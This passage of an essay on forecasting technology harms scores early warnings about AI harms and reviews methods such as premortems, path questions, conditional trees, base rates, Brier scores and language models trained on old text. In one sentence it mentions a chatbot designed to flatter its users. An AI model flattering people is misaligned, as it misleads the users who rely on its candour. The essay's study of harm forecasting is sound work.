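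This is less clearly a harm than fraud is, since the results are correct and mathematicians may catch up with them. But the complaint was foreseeable. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, and many mathematicians disliked a proof that nobody could follow by hand. Ted Chiang's short story "Catching Crumbs from the Table" (2000) imagines human scientists reduced to interpreting the discoveries of enhanced humans, though it doesn't count as a forecast because it is fiction and isn't about AI. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when AI would prove publishable theorems and solve famous problems, but not what mathematicians would lose or gain as a result.

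### A provisional score for AI

The table lists nine harms and three false alarms. Six of the harms are clear hits and two are partial hits, so recall is 67%, or 89% with partial hits. Excluding the delusions and the lost jobs, whose causes are in dispute, recall is 71%, or 86% with partial hits. Precision is 67%, or 73% with partial hits.

These numbers are close to those for social media, but the warnings came earlier. Five of the six hits predate any widely known case of the harm. However, only the 2018 warning about fraud correctly predicted the period in which the harm would occur. If only forecasts with a correct period counted, recall would fall to 11%. Most of the warnings appeared where few politicians would look, such as a psychiatric journal and an academic blog.

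This conclusion is provisional because AI has been in wide use for only four years. RCA's shares crashed nine years after regular broadcasting began, and television's effect on turnout took decades to build up. Some LEAP panellists attribute the high value of AI companies to a bubble, but it is too early to tell whether they are right. A deepfake could still decide an election, and juries may reject the claims against OpenAI. The list also favours successful forecasts, because it is easier to trace what came of a famous warning than to find harms that nobody has yet noticed.

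| Harm | Early warning | Had it begun? | What happened by late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud with faked voices and faces | Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | No | Thefts from 2019, including $25 million from Arup | Hit |
| Hacking done largely by AI | Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | No | Campaign against about thirty organisations, 2025 | Hit, but later than expected |
| False information in law and medicine | Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 | No | Courts penalised lawyers for citing invented cases from 2023 | Hit |
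| Sexual images made without consent | Chesney and Citron, 2018 | Yes, in 2017 | Spread widely; some countries blocked Grok | Hit |
| Students cheating | Sharples, 2022 | No | Almost 7,000 proven cases in Britain in a year | Hit |
| Delusions | Østergaard, 2023 | No known cases | Reported cases from 2025; state lawsuits, 2026 | Hit; cause disputed |
| Lost jobs | Frey and Osborne, 2013 | No | Fewer beginners hired at technology companies | Partial hit: they expected other workers to suffer; cause disputed |
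| Software flaws piling up unrepaired | Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | No | More than 100,000 flaws recorded in 2026 | Partial hit: they were thinking of attackers |
| Solutions outrunning understanding in mathematics | No known forecast | – | Protest by 25 Fields medallists, 2026 | Miss |
| Deepfakes deciding elections | Chesney and Citron, 2018; World Economic Forum, 2024 | – | Few appeared in 2024, with no known effect on a national result | False alarm so far |
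| Floods of fake news from GPT-2 | OpenAI, 2019 | – | No strong evidence of misuse | False alarm |
| Radiologists becoming unnecessary | Hinton, 2016 | – | Hospitals still short of them in 2025 | False alarm so far |

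## Methods AI forecasters could adopt

Earlier forecasters had Delphi surveys, cross-impact analysis and futures wheels, but a Delphi panel or a cross-impact program could cover only the harms that somebody had already listed. AI forecasters have the same problem and some newer methods for dealing with it. Some of these help people think of more harms, and others help them assign dates and probabilities to those harms. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, notes that structured techniques such as scenario planning and threat modelling are common in nuclear safety and flight control but not yet in AI risk assessment.

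### Splitting up "other harms"

In the fault-tree experiments, people gave too little probability to causes that their diagram left out. To avoid this, a forecaster can list the harms that come to mind, give a probability to "some other serious harm", then divide that category into named branches and estimate each one separately. If the branches imply a much higher probability than the original guess, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

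The thirty harms from radio, television, the internet and social media suggest some branches. By a rough count, five hold 26 of them:

- livelihoods and working conditions (6, including newspapers' losses and moderators' trauma)
- crime, fraud and speculation (6, including Brinkley's remedies and the rigged quizzes)
- politics (5, including demagogues and lower turnout)
- damage to the medium itself (5, including interference and spam)
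- attacks on particular people or groups (4, including harassment)

These headings fit the thirty harms partly because they were drawn from those harms. Only four of the nine AI harms clearly fit under them: voice fraud, hacking, sexual images and lost jobs. A forecaster who used them in 2018 would have had no obvious heading for delusions or for false information in medicine and law.

Splitting can also push estimates too high. Suppose a forecaster gives "other harms" a 10% chance, then splits it into four independent branches and gives each 15%. The chance of at least one is now 48%. The two estimates conflict, but the forecaster can't tell from this which is closer to the truth. The experiments showed that splitting changes people's estimates, but not that it makes technology forecasts more accurate.

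*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes two complementary engineering tools for tracing how a harm could happen. An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next, while a fault tree starts with the harm and works back to its causes. A good scenario names the starting hazard, the conditions it needs, the steps in order, the barriers that might stop it and the final harm. For radio in 1922, the hazard would have been stations selling airtime to anyone, the barrier a licensing body willing to refuse renewal, and the harm listeners taking useless medicine.

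### Imagining that it has already gone wrong

In a premortem, people assume that a plan has failed and explain why. *The premortem*, an online review of the evidence, gives the usual steps. The leader describes the plan and announces that it has failed spectacularly. Working alone, each person writes down every possible reason, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading the reasons out, beginning with the project manager. The manager then uses the list to strengthen the plan.

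Forecasters could ask a panel to suppose that it is December 2031, that most schools use AI tutors, and that parents are demanding their removal. Each member would then write an account of what had happened since 2026. This makes them think through the intermediate steps, which Marconi and Bliven skipped. It also gives employees of an AI company permission to describe harms they would otherwise have a reason to keep quiet about.

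The evidence for the premortem is thinner than its reputation suggests. In 1989 the psychologists Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people produced about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened. Gary Klein, who popularised the premortem, wrote in Harvard Business Review's *Performing a Project Premortem* that doing this "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". But *The premortem* points out that Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the extra ones could all have been bad.

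A 2016 study by Gallop and Bischoff examined the quality of the risks people identified. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into small teams and gave each team 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Some teams used a premortem and others used ordinary brainstorming. Senior academics then scored the risks for creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored well on both. They were also better at finding the serious surprises that planners had missed in the real project on which the exercise was based. This last result is the most relevant to transitional harms because it compares the teams' answers with what actually happened, but it comes from a single study of one torpedo project.

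Some of the premortem's advantage may come from asking people to think about failure at all. *Improving Planning*, a thesis, compared premortems with imagining the worst case. Among 72 people working alone, the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons. In a later experiment with 82 people and a more complex plan, the premortem produced more.

*Problems with Premortems* (2021) reports that people who imagined their own failure became less overconfident, but tended to blame bad luck or the weather rather than their own skill or effort. An AI company's staff might similarly blame imagined harms on criminals and careless users, and overlook their own decision to make a chatbot flatter people. Outside forecasters may be less prone to this because they have no failure of their own to excuse.

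*Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes something similar on a larger scale, with people and AI systems writing structured stories about AI failures that have not yet happened. *AI 2027*, one of the earlier scenarios it lists, follows the path closely but gives ordinary harms a small part, so writing a story does not by itself make a forecaster include them.

### Asking the people likely to be hurt

A more direct way to lengthen the list of possible harms is to ask the people who would be affected. Bliss and colleagues suggest methods ranging from focus groups to designing the system with those people, though they do not test whether either works.

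A forecasting team could first list the groups a technology would affect without their choosing it, such as workers it might replace and people whom strangers might use it against. The team would pay a few people from each group to describe what they expect to go wrong. Estimating probabilities takes practice, so the team would leave that to its usual forecasters, giving them questions based on these descriptions.

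The history of the four media gives this some support. The Black women who exposed fake accounts on Twitter in 2014 understood the tactic two years before the Russian campaign. The two forecasts about television that clearly came true were about newspapers and cinemas, whose owners knew what they stood to lose.

Other victims did not foresee the harm. Few village singers in 1946 could have predicted that a transmitter in the nearest city would draw away their audience, and readers did not know that classified advertisements paid for their newspaper's political coverage. People can also exaggerate, and a trade association asked about a rival technology would predict disaster whether or not one was coming. The method is therefore better at finding harms than at judging how likely they are.

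### Catalogues of past harms

Forecasters can also consult a list of things that have already gone wrong. Pang, Santy and colleagues (2024) tested this with computer scientists. Their system, BLIP, uses a language model to find articles about the undesirable consequences of digital technology, summarise each consequence and sort it into one of ten areas, such as health or politics.

Nine researchers who worked on social media, voice assistants or virtual reality listed the undesirable consequences of their own field in three rounds of up to 15 minutes each. On average, they listed 6.1 from memory, another 3.9 by searching online and another 7.0 with BLIP, a catalogue of such consequences. BLIP also made their lists more varied. One researcher first listed only problems of equality, then added consequences for the economy and social relationships after using BLIP.

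The gain is impressive because BLIP came last, after people had run out of ideas. But the fixed order makes it hard to compare BLIP fairly with searching, and nine people is a small sample. Pang and colleagues counted consequences that were real or plausible. They did not test whether people could predict harms that had not yet happened, which is where a catalogue of past harms is likely to be weakest. For example, such a catalogue would have suggested voice fraud more readily than chatbot delusions.

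Other tools, including several described in *RiskLens* (2026), ask a language model to suggest possible harms. AHA! writes examples of how a system's failures could affect different people, and Farsight combines suggested harms with reports of real incidents similar to the user's project. A language model can list a hundred harms in a minute, but their quality may be a problem. Pang and colleagues note that an earlier tool gave rather generic results when it had few or no examples.

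People also have to use the tools. *Anticipating Unintended Consequences of Technology Using Insights from Creativity Support Tools* (Pang and Reinecke, 2023) reports that none of the 20 computer scientists interviewed by Do and colleagues routinely used existing ones, such as cards printed with questions about a design's effects on society.

### Estimating how many harms nobody has named

Forecasters could estimate how many harms their lists miss by borrowing a technique from software inspection. Two people look for faults in the same program separately, and the overlap between their lists indicates how many faults both have missed. Biologists were already using the same reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Applying it to harms is a proposal and not an established use.

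Suppose one panel lists 20 possible harms of AI tutors. A second panel, working independently, lists 15, of which 6 are also on the first list. The second panel has found 6 of the first panel's 20 harms, or 30%. If it is equally good at finding all harms, its 15 must be about 30% of the total, so the total is 15 ÷ 0.3 = 50. More directly:

estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 6 = 50

Together the panels have named 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different harms, so about 21 remain unnamed.

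The estimate will usually be too low if the panels are similar. Two panels of software engineers will think of the same harms and miss the same harms, and the large overlap will make their lists look nearly complete. If the overlap is 10 instead of 6, the estimated total falls to 30 and the estimated number that neither panel named falls to 5.

Even panels that never speak to each other have this problem, because some harms are more obvious than others. Suppose there are really 50 harms, and each panel has an 80% chance of naming each of the 10 most obvious. Of the other 40, the first panel names 30% and the second 17.5%. The lists will again have 20 and 15 entries on average, but the overlap will be about 8.5, which gives an estimate of about 35 instead of 50.

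Choosing very different panels, such as engineers and teachers, reduces the problem. But if each group sees only its own kind of harm, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. The estimate also depends on someone deciding when two entries describe the same harm. Finding 5 matches instead of 6 would raise the estimate from 50 to 60.

An inspector can check an estimate of remaining faults against the ones users later find, but harms may take decades to appear. The estimate of 50 harms would also include some that never happen. It is best treated as a warning that if two quite different panels list few of the same harms, neither should give "other harms" a tiny probability.

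### Five questions about the path

A list of harms becomes a set of forecasts only when each entry has a date and a threshold. AI forecasters tend to do this for capabilities instead. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that many leading AI companies' safety frameworks also concentrate on what models can do.

One of the tasks in the AI Impacts survey was to provide telephone banking services as well as human operators can. It is reasonable to ask when AI will do this, but a date doesn't cover what happens to customers or staff. The table replaces that question with five about the transition, using illustrative thresholds.

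| Path question | What it tracks |
|---|---|
| If researchers telephone the 20 largest American retail banks in the first week of December 2028, will an AI system answer at least 15 of the calls? | How fast banks adopt it |
| Will the Bureau of Labor Statistics' estimate of the number of customer service representatives be at least 25% lower for May 2029 than for May 2025? | Lost jobs |
| Will Americans report at least twice as much money lost to fraud that began with a phone call in 2029 as in 2025, according to the Federal Trade Commission? | Criminals imitating banks |
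| Before 1 January 2029, will an American court or regulator order a bank to pay customers at least $10 million because an AI system misinformed them? | Bad advice |
| Before 1 January 2029, will Congress pass a law entitling people who call a bank to speak to a person? | How fast the law adjusts |

To write such questions, a forecaster picks a plausible harm, finds someone who already measures it, and sets a threshold that would matter but may not be reached. The fourth question needs a high threshold because small cases already exist. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars after its chatbot misinformed him about fares. Consulting people likely to be hurt might add a sixth question, perhaps about callers with a stammer whom the system keeps interrupting.

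Forecasters should ask about an AI capability as well as the harms that could follow from it. If AI masters telephone banking two years earlier than forecast, they can bring forward their estimates for fraud and job losses. Asking each question for several target years also helps, because a legislature needs to know whether a harm with a 40% chance of occurring by 2029 has a 5% or a 30% chance by 2027.

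Nobody seems to have tested whether panels that answer path questions give better warnings than panels that do not. The best evidence shows only that the format is workable, since the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's question about cybercrime losses already has a date, a threshold and an official source. The main danger is that forecasters will ask only about harms that somebody measures. In 1923, for example, no agency was counting the listeners who bought Brinkley's remedies. Official figures also don't separate causes. A recession could cut customer service jobs by 25% even if AI played no part, so a "yes" to the second question would not show that AI caused the losses.

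### Conditional trees

There are far more possible path questions than a panel can answer. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute chose questions about AI and human extinction. Its staff interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would change that estimate, usually at three successive dates. Staff turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimate of extinction.

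The value of a question depends on both. In simplified form, suppose a forecaster puts the final outcome at 10%. An event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate rises to 30%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 5%. The expected change is:

0.2 × 20 points + 0.8 × 5 points = 8 points

A more dramatic event might raise the estimate to 90%, but if it has only a 1% chance of happening, the expected change is about 1.6 points, so the first question is five times as useful.

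McCaslin and colleagues asked experts in interviews what would change their minds, then compared some of the resulting questions with the AI questions most popular with the public on two forecasting websites. Among questions that would have an answer by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative. They were also more often about concrete harms (20%, compared with 7% of the website questions).

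The result is preliminary because only eight people rated the questions, and they spent no more than a minute on each. Even the best question, about large-scale deaths from AI and an ineffective response, would on average resolve only about 6% of the raters' uncertainty. The process also took a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models or crowds could do some of it.

For transitional harms, the larger problem is that the tree ends with a question about extinction. Other questions are chosen for how much their answers would change the extinction forecast, so one about students cheating with AI would score close to zero, however common cheating became. Forecasters could instead end the tree with a question about a transitional harm, such as "Will fewer than half of American adults trust a phone call from their bank in 2035?" Interviewers would then look for signs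 of that harm. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) shows how a website can present the result. It lists the extinction question next to four nearer-term events, and users forecast how each event would change the answer.

### Base rates

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable cases. Forecasters who start from one are less likely to be swayed by their feelings about a new technology. In geopolitical forecasting tournaments in the early 2010s, about an hour of training that included the use of base rates improved accuracy by roughly 6% to 11%. There is no similar test of forecasts about the harms of AI.

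The obvious source of data is the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from volunteers. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in it for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. A forecaster would choose a type of incident, count the cases in each year, divide by the number of people using AI that year and project the rate forward.

Dividing the number of harm reports by the number of users can reverse the apparent trend. If reports of a certain harm rose from 10 to 20 while users rose from 200 million to 800 million, reports per user halved, but the total that courts and hospitals have to deal with doubled.

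Incident counts depend on what journalists report and volunteers enter, so a rise may mean only that more people are looking for incidents. Gradual harms hardly appear in these counts. No incident report would have recorded television's effect on voter turnout, because the effect was spread across many people and years.

A new kind of harm has no incidents to count, but older technologies can supply a rough figure. Somebody used each of the four earlier media to deceive its audience on a large scale, from Brinkley to the Russian accounts, and two of the four, radio and the internet, had a crash in their companies' shares. With so few cases, statisticians often use a formula due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which stops a short record from producing a forecast of 0% or 100%:

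probability next time = (times it happened + 1) ÷ (number of cases + 2)

This gives 5 ÷ 6, or 83%, for large-scale deception, and 3 ÷ 6, or 50%, for a crash in shares. These numbers are only a starting point, because four media that people studied for their importance are a poor sample. They would still have been more useful in 2022 than no forecast.

### Experiments on technologies that don't exist yet

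Forecasters can sometimes observe how people will behave with a technology before it arrives. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) proposes that behavioural scientists simulate a future technology, randomly assign volunteers to different versions of it, and measure what they do. The simplest simulation is a written description. Better ones use a mock app, virtual reality, or a person secretly playing the part of the machine.

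Their own work on self-driving cars is the main example. Volunteers said whom a car should save when it could not avoid a crash. They wanted cars to save as many lives as possible, but preferred to buy ones that protected their passengers. A later version collected more than 40 million decisions from around the world. Other experiments, about a decade ago, found that people cooperated less with machines than with other people, partly because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine.

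The method provides evidence about people's habits and reactions, which researchers can't learn from the device alone. For telephone banking, they could call volunteers using either a real bank's assistant or an impostor with the same voice, and count how many reveal a password.

Rahwan and colleagues warn that the results may not hold, because volunteers may not behave like real users, the technology may turn out differently, and society may change in the meantime. Twenty years ago, researchers asked people how they felt about improving their minds with nanotechnology, which never developed in that direction. Rahwan and colleagues therefore recommend studying technologies that have at least a working small-scale prototype, and effects that appear quickly and are moderate in size. They suggest breaking AI into narrower uses, such as medical triage.

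Those limits exclude many transitional harms. An experiment in 2003 might have found that students felt worse after comparing themselves with classmates online, but it could not have found that a free advertising website would lead newspapers to cut their political staff, because that harm developed over several years as the newspaper business changed.

### Longer lists and false alarms

Most of these methods produce more warnings, and critics can reasonably object that most of the extra warnings will be wrong. The famines Ehrlich predicted and the expected wave of election deepfakes were both prominent false alarms. Forecasters can respond to this objection by attaching a probability to each harm and scoring both false alarms and missed harms.

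The usual score for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives 60% to a harm that occurs scores (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all their forecasts, and lower is better.

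Suppose ten harms are possible and three occur. Ann says all ten are certain. Ben says that one of the three that occur is certain and that the other nine harms will not happen. Cara gives 60%, 60% and 20% to the three that occur, 20% to one that does not, and 5% to each of the other six. As in the earlier example, preparing for a harm costs $20 million and prevents a loss of $150 million, so a government should prepare whenever the probability is above about 13%. The table counts only forecasts above that level as warnings.

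| Forecaster | Recall | Precision | Brier score | Net saving if the government follows the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 100% | 30% | 0.70 | $250 million |
| Ben | 33% | 100% | 0.20 | $130 million |
| Cara | 100% | 75% | 0.10 | $370 million |

Cara's list is as long as Ann's, but the government can tell from her probabilities which six harms it can ignore. Ann has a much worse Brier score than Ben but saves the government more money, because in this example a missed harm costs far more than an unnecessary precaution. If precautions were expensive or harmful in themselves, Ben could come out ahead. A forecasting group should therefore publish recall and precision alongside the Brier score. It should also count any harm that occurs without appearing on the list as a forecast of 0%, so that forecasters can't improve their scores by leaving difficult harms out.

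A warning can help prevent the harm it predicts, so forecasters can give two probabilities of that harm, one if a particular precaution is taken and one if it isn't. If the precaution is taken, only the first is scored. The second can't be checked directly, but the two together record in advance how much the forecaster expected the precaution to reduce the risk.

### Testing methods on the past

New forecasts would take decades to show which of these methods works best. Testing the methods on old technologies would be quicker, but people already know how radio, for example, turned out, and ordinary language models have been trained on text that describes it. Even for recent events, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that developers' stated knowledge cutoffs are unreliable, and that only a model's release date is a safe limit on what it could have learned.

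Several groups have trained language models only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained on English text published between 1700 and 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model trained on text up to the end of 1930. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists others, including ChronoGPT, a series with a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024.

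These dates happen to suit the four media well. TypewriterLM's text ends before public broadcasting began, talkie's text ends before American shops sold television sets, and the text for the 2003 version of ChronoGPT ends before Facebook launched. A researcher could tell talkie that most homes will soon have television and ask what will go wrong, using a plain question in half the trials and a premortem in the other half. The researcher would then count how many of the seven harms in the television table each set of answers predicted, and how many predicted harms never happened. Luo and colleagues mention forecasting from the past as a future use, but nobody appears to have run such a test on harms.

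The models are still weak. Luo and colleagues tested several of them on events before and after their cutoff dates. The better version of TypewriterLM correctly explained and dated only 6% of events before 1913, while talkie did so for 35% of events before its own cutoff. A model this weak could miss a harm that people in 1930 could have foreseen.

Later knowledge also leaks into these models. Text about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 got into TypewriterLM's training data because a library had dated every volume of a long-running series by the year the series began. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Such leaks are rare, but one leaked harm in a list of seven would raise recall by 14 percentage points. Levine and colleagues also used Anthropic's Claude models to train talkie to hold a conversation, and they acknowledge that this makes its replies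 modern in some ways.

The kind of old text a model is trained on matters as much as its date. About 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books in Harvard's library, whereas talkie was also trained on newspapers, periodicals and patents. The 1922 warning that nobody would pay for radio programmes appeared in a hobbyists' magazine, and a collection of books alone would probably contain nothing like it.
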